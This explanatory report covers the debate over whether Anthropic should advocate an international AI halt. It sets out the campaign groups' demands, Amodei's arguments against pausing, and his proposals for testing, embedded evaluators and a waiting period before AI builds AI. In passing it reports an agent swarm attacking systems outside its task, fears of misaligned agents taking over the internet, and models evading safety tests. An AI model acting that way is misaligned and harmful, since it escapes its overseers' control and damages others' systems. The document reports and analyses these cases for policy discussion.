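# Why Anthropic will not call for an AI pause, and the case made by those who want a halt

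## The company, the campaigners and the different things called a pause

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that develops the Claude models. Its founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and started Anthropic in 2021 because they were concerned about the risks of AI. It is now one of the leading AI developers. In November 2026 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock market flotation in history according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

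Anthropic also warns in public that AI could do catastrophic harm. Amodei says the company builds it anyway because many others can build it too, and the size of the risk depends on how they go about it. He hopes rivals will copy the safety practices of a careful and commercially successful company, which he calls a "race to the top". Several campaign groups agree that AI could be catastrophic but reject his plan. They think a company that believes this should ask governments to stop the work everywhere, which Anthropic has declined to do.

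### The technical terms

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run enormous quantities of data through it on specialised chips and adjust it until it performs well. The first stage, pretraining, takes the longest and costs the most. Calls for a pause mostly concern the training of new and more capable models, not the use of existing ones. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and existing products such as ChatGPT would go on working as they do today.

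A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built it, though several companies are trying.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, but people use the term for different degrees of automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post of June 2026, reserves it for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, and says "we are not there yet". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement was already starting to happen across the industry. He meant the milder, more familiar case in which models do a growing share of the work while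 people remain in charge. In both cases, the worry is that if AI accelerates its own development, the people responsible for alignment may not keep up.

### The groups that want a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit founded in 2000, is the oldest of the campaigning organisations. Its research helped to establish alignment as a field, according to *Malo Bourgon*, the Institute for Security and Technology's profile of MIRI's chief executive. Until about 2022 MIRI worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without disaster. It has since turned to warning of the danger, as MIRI (2025) told its donors, and now has a communications team and a governance team. Nate Soares, its president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known thinker, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller whose title summarises its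 thesis. The governance team has drafted an international agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

PauseAI is a protest movement. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023, and its members held their first demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has chapters in about a dozen countries. Its volunteers have gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and outside the London office of Google DeepMind, which they accuse of breaking its safety commitments. Maxime Fournes runs the global organisation. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which Matilda da Rui and Fournes describe as a separate body with its own leadership and approach. PauseAI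 wants frontier development to stop until "we can prove it's safe and keep it under democratic control". This sets a condition for resuming but no end date, so the stop could last a very long time despite the movement's name.

ControlAI is a non-profit that lobbies politicians for an international ban on the development of superintelligence. Andrea Miotti is its founder and chief executive. It operates in Britain and the United States, drafting bills, briefing lawmakers, and producing videos and advertising campaigns. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a favourable assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, its British team of about three full-time advisers started with no contacts in December 2024 and sixteen months later had 125 parliamentarians from several parties behind a statement on extinction risk and the need for binding regulation.

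Two of the groups speak of stopping frontier development and the third of stopping superintelligence, but all three want governments to impose the halt across borders. This report calls each of these demands an "international halt", meaning an agreement among states to stop work towards superintelligence, with enforcement and verification and no fixed end. The groups are very small compared with the companies they criticise. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Anthropic's share sale raised more than ten thousand times as much, which helps to explain why campaigners care what Anthropic says in public.

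### How the question became public in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It now has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's website. The Decoder reported that early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

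The letter's signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that would "include all key actors", as quoted in *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. A company could therefore have endorsed the most famous call for an AI pause without offering to stop by itself, although people often remember the letter as a demand that companies stop one by one.

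The laboratories did not pause. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI quotes the sentence in its argument for a rapid policy response. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story written as a news report about Anthropic stopping, mentions all three signatures.

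The sentence contains no request for a pause or any other policy. Campaigners can fairly cite it as evidence of what Amodei thought was at stake in 2023, but not as a promise.

### Four acts that share a name

The two documents of 2023 popularised the word "pause", which has caused confusion since. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause". The Internet Governance Project, a group of policy researchers who think a global pause unworkable, also read the post as a revival of the 2023 call. ControlAI, which would have welcomed such a call, denied in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that Anthropic had made one. It pointed to a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether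 the company wanted the industry to slow or pause. Clark began his answer by saying that Anthropic had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it".

ControlAI is right about the wording. Wanting the ability to pause AI development is different from calling for a pause. But the two were easy to confuse, because people were using "pause" to mean at least four different acts.

A company can stop training more capable models whether or not its rivals do the same, but it alone then bears the disadvantage. Rodriguez says that each week a company holds back, its competitors can release something better and take its customers, investors and best researchers. Anthropic's June post made a similar point about safety. According to Fudan University's summary, a single laboratory that halted would fall behind without achieving the wider purpose of halting.

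The company can also make a conditional pledge, a public promise to stop if all the other leading developers stop too. Such a pledge requires a way to check that the others have stopped, and it may never take effect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, treats Anthropic's June statement as this type of pledge and dismisses it as one "that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. ControlAI found no concrete commitment in the same statement. A conditional pledge covers only the company's own conduct and includes no request for governments to act.

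To advocate an international halt, the company would openly ask governments, in testimony, in essays and through its lobbyists, to agree to stop work towards superintelligence and to bind every developer, itself included. It could keep training models in the meantime. This is what MIRI and ControlAI most want to hear from Anthropic, and it is easy to mistake weaker statements for it. In July 2026, for instance, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to use those tools.

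Finally, a company can slow down without stopping. Anthropic calls this "pacing", and Amodei has said explicitly that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could strengthen its security and alignment work. Smaller research projects continued. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a delay, and UA.News called it a pause. Both words are defensible, since Anthropic did put off one large training run. It was not a stop in the sense that the campaigners intend, because Anthropic chose the length and made clear from the start that it meant to resume.

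People combine these acts in different ways. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants activists to work for a global pause lasting decades, but he denies that a safety-minded company is obliged to stop by itself. (SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".) Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly as a signal to China, and wants negotiators to then seek an international deal. The two men want much the same agreement but disagree about who should stop before it exists.

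### Why refusing to stop alone does not settle the matter

A skipper, for example, may believe that the cod off her harbour will disappear if every boat keeps fishing. If she alone stops, the other crews will catch most of what she leaves, she will be unable to pay her own crew, and the cod will disappear anyway. So she keeps fishing. She could still promise to stop on the day the other boats do, and she could tell the fisheries minister that he should close the waters to everyone. She gives up nothing by making the promise until the others accept it, though she would lose some goodwill among the other crews by talking to the minister. If she refuses to do either, she can't justify it by saying that the others would carry on, because both proposals are designed for the case in which they stop too. She would need another reason, such as that nobody could police a closure, that the town needs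 the fish too badly, or that the minister would not take her seriously.

The comparison favours Anthropic by understating its influence. One boat among many has little effect on the cod, whereas a leading AI developer helps set the speed of the whole field. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Some critics think that is reason enough for Anthropic to stop alone. But someone who thinks Anthropic should keep training models for now can still think it should publicly ask governments for a halt.

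The central question is therefore whether Anthropic, given what it says about the danger, should publicly advocate an international halt. The company and its critics disagree about the risk. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, although he also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The campaigners have to show that the call for a halt follows from beliefs the company already admits to, because an argument that assumes MIRI is right, though easy to make, would persuade nobody at Anthropic.

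In November 2026, Amodei replied that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". This goes further than saying Anthropic should not stop by itself. If it is correct, it also counts against an international halt.

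## Anthropic's case against stopping or pausing

Amodei now argues that a halt is infeasible, and that it would be undesirable even if governments could arrange one. He has opposed a pause for years. In 2024, according to ControlAI, he called it the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position". His reasons have changed since then, and so has his attitude to slowing down.

### What Anthropic's leaders said, 2025 to 2026

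In a 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Amodei bluntly called a pause "just not possible" (*A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He said that America's adversaries would go on making the technology, and that anyone who proposed even slight restraint would have "many trillions of dollars of capital" against them. He also said that AI could threaten civilisation and that we should not take "idle chances" with a risk of that size. But he said he understands the harm slow progress does, because members of his family died of diseases that doctors could cure a few years later.

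Both reasons concern what other people would do, and neither implies a pause would be bad. The second is about investors rather than foreign governments, and it has become more awkward because some of the investors' money is now in Anthropic.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple", little more than the right combination of data and computation, so if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he argued that authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is too valuable to them and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a ban. He thought a "slight moderation" was the most that was possible. Democracies could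 gain a lead of a few years by denying autocracies advanced chips and the equipment for making them, then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully.

He did not rule out stronger measures later, and wrote in the same essay that there is a "decent chance" the world will reach a point where much more significant action is warranted. He first wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and to know enough about the danger to write rules that would address it.

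The third statement, *When AI builds itself*, came on 4 June 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, and it was noticeably warmer towards a pause than the earlier statements. It said that slowing AI "would likely be a good thing" if the world could do so effectively, but it described practical obstacles. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its ingredients have many ordinary uses, and whoever cheated could take the lead. Somebody would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

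Favaro and Clark thought these problems might be solvable. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that countries can verify limits on a complex technology. But such arrangements took decades to build, they wrote, and "we don't have that long". In January Amodei had given the lack of enforcement as a reason to dismiss the idea of stopping, but in June his colleagues proposed working on enforcement.

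In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." This is hard to reconcile with his view eight months earlier that substantial slowing was untenable, although he still wanted to preserve the American lead. He gave two reasons for the change. Since about the summer, AI had begun to drastically speed up its own development. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage.

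In the sequel, on 30 November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". His reasons here mainly explain why he doesn't want a pause, and his case that one is infeasible is in the earlier statements.

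### What the June post asked for

In its June post, Anthropic said only that having the option of slowing or pausing would be good, because it would let society and alignment research keep up. Many people believe that Anthropic has already called for a pause because of how the press covered the post. Fortune was one of many outlets that reported it as such a call, and ControlAI says that similar headlines ran around the world. Other journalists were more careful. Quartz (2026) reported a call for a "coordinated mechanism" that would let developers and governments slow or pause together. Scientific American printed Anthropic's sentence in full and summarised it as saying that frontier companies should be ready to slow down.

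Favaro and Clark promised that the Anthropic Institute would research the verification systems a pause would need. They also wrote that if such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is weaker than a conditional pledge, because they wrote "we expect" rather than "we will", and the condition depends on systems that do not exist yet. In the post, they did not ask governments to start negotiating a halt.

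ControlAI corrected the headlines within about a week and accused Anthropic of being deliberately vague. It argued that Anthropic and OpenAI, which published a similar post a few days later, both speak to two audiences. In its view, worried employees, politicians and voters hear concern about the risks, while investors and enthusiasts hear that the work will continue, and neither company commits to changing course.

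ControlAI's main evidence was Clark's CNN interview. Anderson Cooper asked about the dangers of AI that improves itself. By ControlAI's account, Clark skipped the loss of human control, which his own post had discussed, and talked about how people might verify and trust the systems. He compared them to "hundreds or thousands of new colleagues" arriving in the newsroom. When Cooper asked about a pause, Clark said Anthropic would keep building.

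ControlAI's correction is sound, but its claim about motive is harder to establish. Clark did not contradict the post, because a company that will pause only when its rivals do can consistently say it is carrying on until then. Cautious wording may also be a compromise between colleagues who disagree. But readers in June could not tell from the post whether Anthropic favoured an international halt, and Clark passed up an easy chance to say on television that it did.

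### What the argument rests on

Together these statements rely on five premises: that the method for building AI is simple, that authoritarian states would keep developing it if others stopped, that a company loses its influence if it stops alone, that the benefits are large, and that people can build AI safely. They do not all count against the same proposal.

The simplicity of the recipe is a reason to think a pause infeasible. This argument is strongest against a unilateral stop, since competitors who know the method can quickly fill the gap. It is weaker against an international halt, because developers also need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Amodei relies on this himself when he proposes to hold autocracies back for years by restricting their chip supply. In a footnote to the January essay, he says that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If governments can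 keep chips from a country that wants them, they already have part of what they would need to police a country that had agreed to stop. Chip controls would not be enough on their own, because better algorithms gradually reduce the number of chips a developer needs, which could help a hidden project.

Amodei's premise about authoritarian states supports both complaints. If China would never stop, a worldwide pause is infeasible, and a pause only in the democracies is undesirable because China would build powerful AI first. But the second complaint assumes that China carries on. An enforced international halt would stop China too, so the premise is an objection to that proposal only as a prediction that China would refuse or cheat.

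Lifland would pause first and try very hard to negotiate, rather than assume that the Chinese government would race whatever happened. He would resume only if it seemed determined to do so, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei can fairly object that the United States would use up some of its lead in the meantime. He also wants talks with China, but he does not want to stop work during them.

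The point about influence may be a good reason for Anthropic to keep training models while its competitors do, but it doesn't apply to a halt that binds every company. In its June post, Anthropic concedes that one laboratory could pause immediately, but says this would mainly change which company was in front.

Unlike the other arguments, the benefits of AI and the possibility of developing it safely count against every kind of stop, including one that all countries honour. Amodei has personal reasons to care about the benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people will die in each year of delay whom AI could have saved, and a halt with no end date could lead to a great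 many such deaths. Researchers could still use existing models during a halt, which would reduce the loss, though his forecast depends on models continuing to improve.

Whether that loss is worth bearing depends on the last premise, that AI companies can build the technology safely at something like the present pace. If they can, a long halt sacrifices the benefits for very little, but otherwise the benefits never arrive. Amodei defends his optimism mainly in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Pessimists argue that a model trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. He calls this a "vague conceptual argument" that people have mistaken for proof. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are more complicated than that, with a range of humanlike motivations picked up from human writing. He still accepts that misalignment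 is "a real risk with a measurable probability".

This rebuts the claim that disaster is certain, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, and a person can want a halt without being certain of disaster. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI does some of the safety research. He says America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

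The argument that a halt is infeasible is also weaker than it seems. Amodei writes that US policymakers have largely rejected even chip export controls and light regulation, and Anthropic has kept advocating both "very hard". If it thought an international halt was desirable but unlikely, it would have the same reason to call for one. Anthropic must mainly be holding back because it believes a halt is undesirable, or because of the downsides it sees in asking.

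### The race to the top

Anthropic also wants to carry on because it expects to improve its rivals' practices. According to Amodei's November essay, other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its detailed risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Most of all, its practices attract talented people, and competitors notice. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

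Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He does concede a "real tension". A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but taking the lead also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years, at times giving up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead, and that its record validates the strategy.

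The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and is drawing other companies into both races. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how high the resulting standards are, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He also points to a footnote in which Amodei says that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could stay in second place, where it would have less influence on other companies but would also speed them up less. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, in which case rivals would be copying something that mattered less to recruits than it appeared to.

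Mowshowitz also objects to what he calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the idea that competent people taking moderate care can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He grants that this is largely true of today's systems, where safeguards do solve most of the problems, but he doubts it will hold for superintelligence. He says Amodei asserts the theory more than he argues for it, and thinks Amodei has to believe it because nothing else would justify the race to the top.

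There is little evidence for or against the race to the top as a strategy. Amodei cites his own experience of recruiting but gives no figures, and nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed. Others do seem to have imitated some of its practices. After Anthropic invited outside evaluators into the company in September, for example, a White House accord with the industry recommended similar steps. But companies copy a practice when it helps them hire or sell, or when it requires little of them. If one company stopped, rivals that kept going would gain customers and staff. The strategy might therefore spread better testing throughout the industry without ever producing a halt, which would require governments to act.

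### What to do with the extra time

Amodei has another objection to a pause, which would apply even if everyone took part. "The question was always: *what would you do with the extra time*?" he wrote in September. He thinks there was no good answer in 2023. That year's models could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

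He now thinks the answer has changed. Current models misbehave in revealing ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and companies spent that time on alignment, they could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants to use the technology.

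NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four kinds of work he has in mind. The most mundane is running the laboratories better, which includes monitoring the models and keeping them inside sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments where developers test them. The companies would also do more alignment research and more interpretability, which is the attempt to see what is happening inside a model and explain its behaviour. The fourth is testing, where developers need broader tests and independent audits because powerful models may be able to evade the present tests.

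The argument gives Amodei a principled reason to support a slowdown in 2026 after rejecting one in 2023. It also suggests why he might prefer slowing down to stopping, though he doesn't say so. If researchers learn about dangerous models by studying models that are nearly as dangerous, a long halt would eventually leave them with little new to learn. On this view, it would be best to spend longer with each generation of models before moving on to the next.

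One weakness in his case against a 2023 pause is that he considers only what researchers could have learned from the models of the day. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that verification systems for other technologies took decades to build, and regretted that the world does not have that long for AI. Diplomats and engineers who started work on verification in 2023 would have had three more years, and they didn't need powerful models to study. A six-month pause would have been too short to finish the job, and governments could have started without one, but working on verification would have been a useful way to spend the extra time.

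Critics can also accept the argument and ask for more time. If a year or two with today's models would greatly reduce the risk, five years might reduce it further, and Amodei would have to show that the gains run out before then. If the gold mine is "almost endless", researchers seem unlikely to exhaust it in two years.

### Whether a pause could backfire

Other writers have argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, made the best-known early version of this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. She gave three reasons. Alignment research would suffer because researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Capabilities research would continue in secret or move to countries with looser rules. And when the pause ended, AI might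 advance suddenly, because chips and algorithms would have kept improving during the pause and developers could use all the improvements at once.

The first argument, Amodei's point about bacteria, has lost much of its strength because, as he says, models worth studying now exist. The second is a serious objection to any pause that leaves countries out. It is weaker against an international halt, which is meant to prevent that, although poor enforcement would still favour whoever cheated. The third, the danger of a sudden jump, probably holds up best. That danger was a particular problem for the six-month pause debated in 2023, which covered only the training of large models. Governments could reduce it by limiting the stock of chips as well as their use, and by lifting the restrictions gradually, but both measures would make the agreement more intrusive and harder to negotiate.

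The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger widely known, published a paper in 2026 called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. They will all die anyway, most of them within decades, and superintelligence might produce medicine that lets them live far longer, so he compares building it to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease. Suppose that people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if it arrived and went well. Building it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to roughly 40. Many of his more careful models favour moving quickly to the threshold of superintelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment.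 He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

The usual reply is that he has left out future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, and anyone who gives those lives much weight will accept a long delay to reduce the risk slightly.

But Bostrom's figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it does not settle whether a delay would be worthwhile, even for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If those deaths are the main harm of waiting, a one-year delay is worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Amodei believes that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so unless he thinks the risk is already tiny, a delay of that length is easily worthwhile. A twenty-year halt would have to reduce the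 risk by something like 15 points. MIRI, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, would readily accept such a halt if it produced a safer method. Amodei thinks that careful companies can make the risk very small without a halt, and on that assumption a halt could not reduce it by 15 points.

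## What Anthropic proposes instead, and how much delay it would buy

Amodei wants to gain time for safety work without stopping development, and his proposals have become more demanding. In June 2026 he asked governments to test frontier models before companies deployed them. By the end of November he also wanted a law setting a minimum wait before a company could use one model to build the next, and Anthropic had imposed a much shorter wait on itself.

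### Testing models before deployment

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked lawmakers for transparency. It supported state laws, including California's and New York's, that require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that stricter rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so legislators would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security.

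He now wanted AI regulated somewhat as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. An independent body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or order the company to withdraw it. To stop officials from abusing this power, he would confine it to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

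The June proposal covered deployment, so it might have done little to slow development. A company could keep a model off the market and still use it in its own laboratory to help build a stronger one, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. Amodei expected to ask for more eventually. He wrote that AI might "perhaps relatively soon" become less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and that governments might then need harsher measures, but he didn't want us to "get ahead of ourselves".

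### The three steps of September

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei turned from finished models to the work inside the laboratories. He defined pacing as making sure that companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

The first proposal is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts from organisations such as the model-testing group METR with roughly the same access as employees. They would watch how a company trains its models, test the results and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and evaluators have since started work there. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to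 frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no current rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, so they would need the government's help. Amodei did not want companies to wait for legislation before starting on voluntary standards. As quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought the standards would work better if permanent evaluators could check that everyone followed them.

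The third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, above all with China. Amodei wanted the United States to pursue this while protecting its lead. It would keep its export controls on chips, guard its models against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, the September essay describes four ascending levels of agreement with China. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The highest is a full pause.

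On this account, Amodei doesn't reject every pause. This fits his November statement that pausing is infeasible, since a pause could be infeasible now but possible after years of diplomacy. It fits less well with his statement that pausing is undesirable, because two of his reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would still apply if China stopped.

Still, he presents a full pause as the furthest of several possible steps and does not ask governments to take it. In September he hoped that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would agree on the biological weapons ban when they met later that month. According to *Silly* (2026), a blog post that ridicules both ideas, he called a joint speed limit a longer-term aim that would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives. A full pause would presumably be even harder to achieve.

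In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser objected to Amodei's tone and thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after he had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The American and Chinese governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI that month, so Amodei's essay evidently did not prevent talks. But a dialogue commits neither country to any of the four levels.

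### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He had concluded that voluntary measures would not be enough because only a law could make every company comply.

Much of this was familiar from June and September, but he now wanted the rules to apply earlier in a model's life. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. This closes the gap in the June proposal, at least in principle, because a company could no longer avoid the rules by not releasing a dangerous model.

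Amodei thinks that full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, but he sees nothing remarkable in using AI for tasks such as writing code that filters training data. His speed limit, a new proposal, is meant to draw a line between the two. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

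Amodei presents the principles as a minimum. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that obeys the federal rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz also reports Amodei's argument that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. Amodei supports three bills for that purpose. He is therefore willing to give up some of the American lead for safety, but disagrees with his critics about how much.

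### What Anthropic did without waiting for a law

In the same essay Amodei announced two delays, one of which pushed back the next flagship model's pretraining by at least six weeks, to January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the security work was not satisfactory by then.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes some of the ways Anthropic is using the time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes the models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) harder to steal. It has also dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

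Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Amodei called the waiting period a "first small step" towards the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

The exemption makes the waiting period more useful than a simple delay. For two weeks, people working on safety can use the best available model while people working on capabilities cannot. If AI is useful for safety research, safety gains a little on capabilities with each new model. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, had already called the unilateral measures of September modest, and the November measures are also modest in the amount of delay they add.

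### How much delay the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has tried to estimate the delay. Lifland, who works there, published the results the day after Amodei's essay. They refer to two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would let companies fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. For the six-week delay, he gives a single figure for the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general.

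| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | It starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | It applies throughout the period when AI is rapidly taking over AI research | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
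| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Other research and development continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and Lifland says the uncertainty about the longer waiting period is high. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Nobody can check such forecasts against experience, because no company has yet automated its research. They are probably more reliable for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

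Lifland's estimate applies the 60 to 90 day wait to every small improvement, an assumption he rightly calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If companies could use a series of slightly better models without waiting, the law would add less delay than the table shows.

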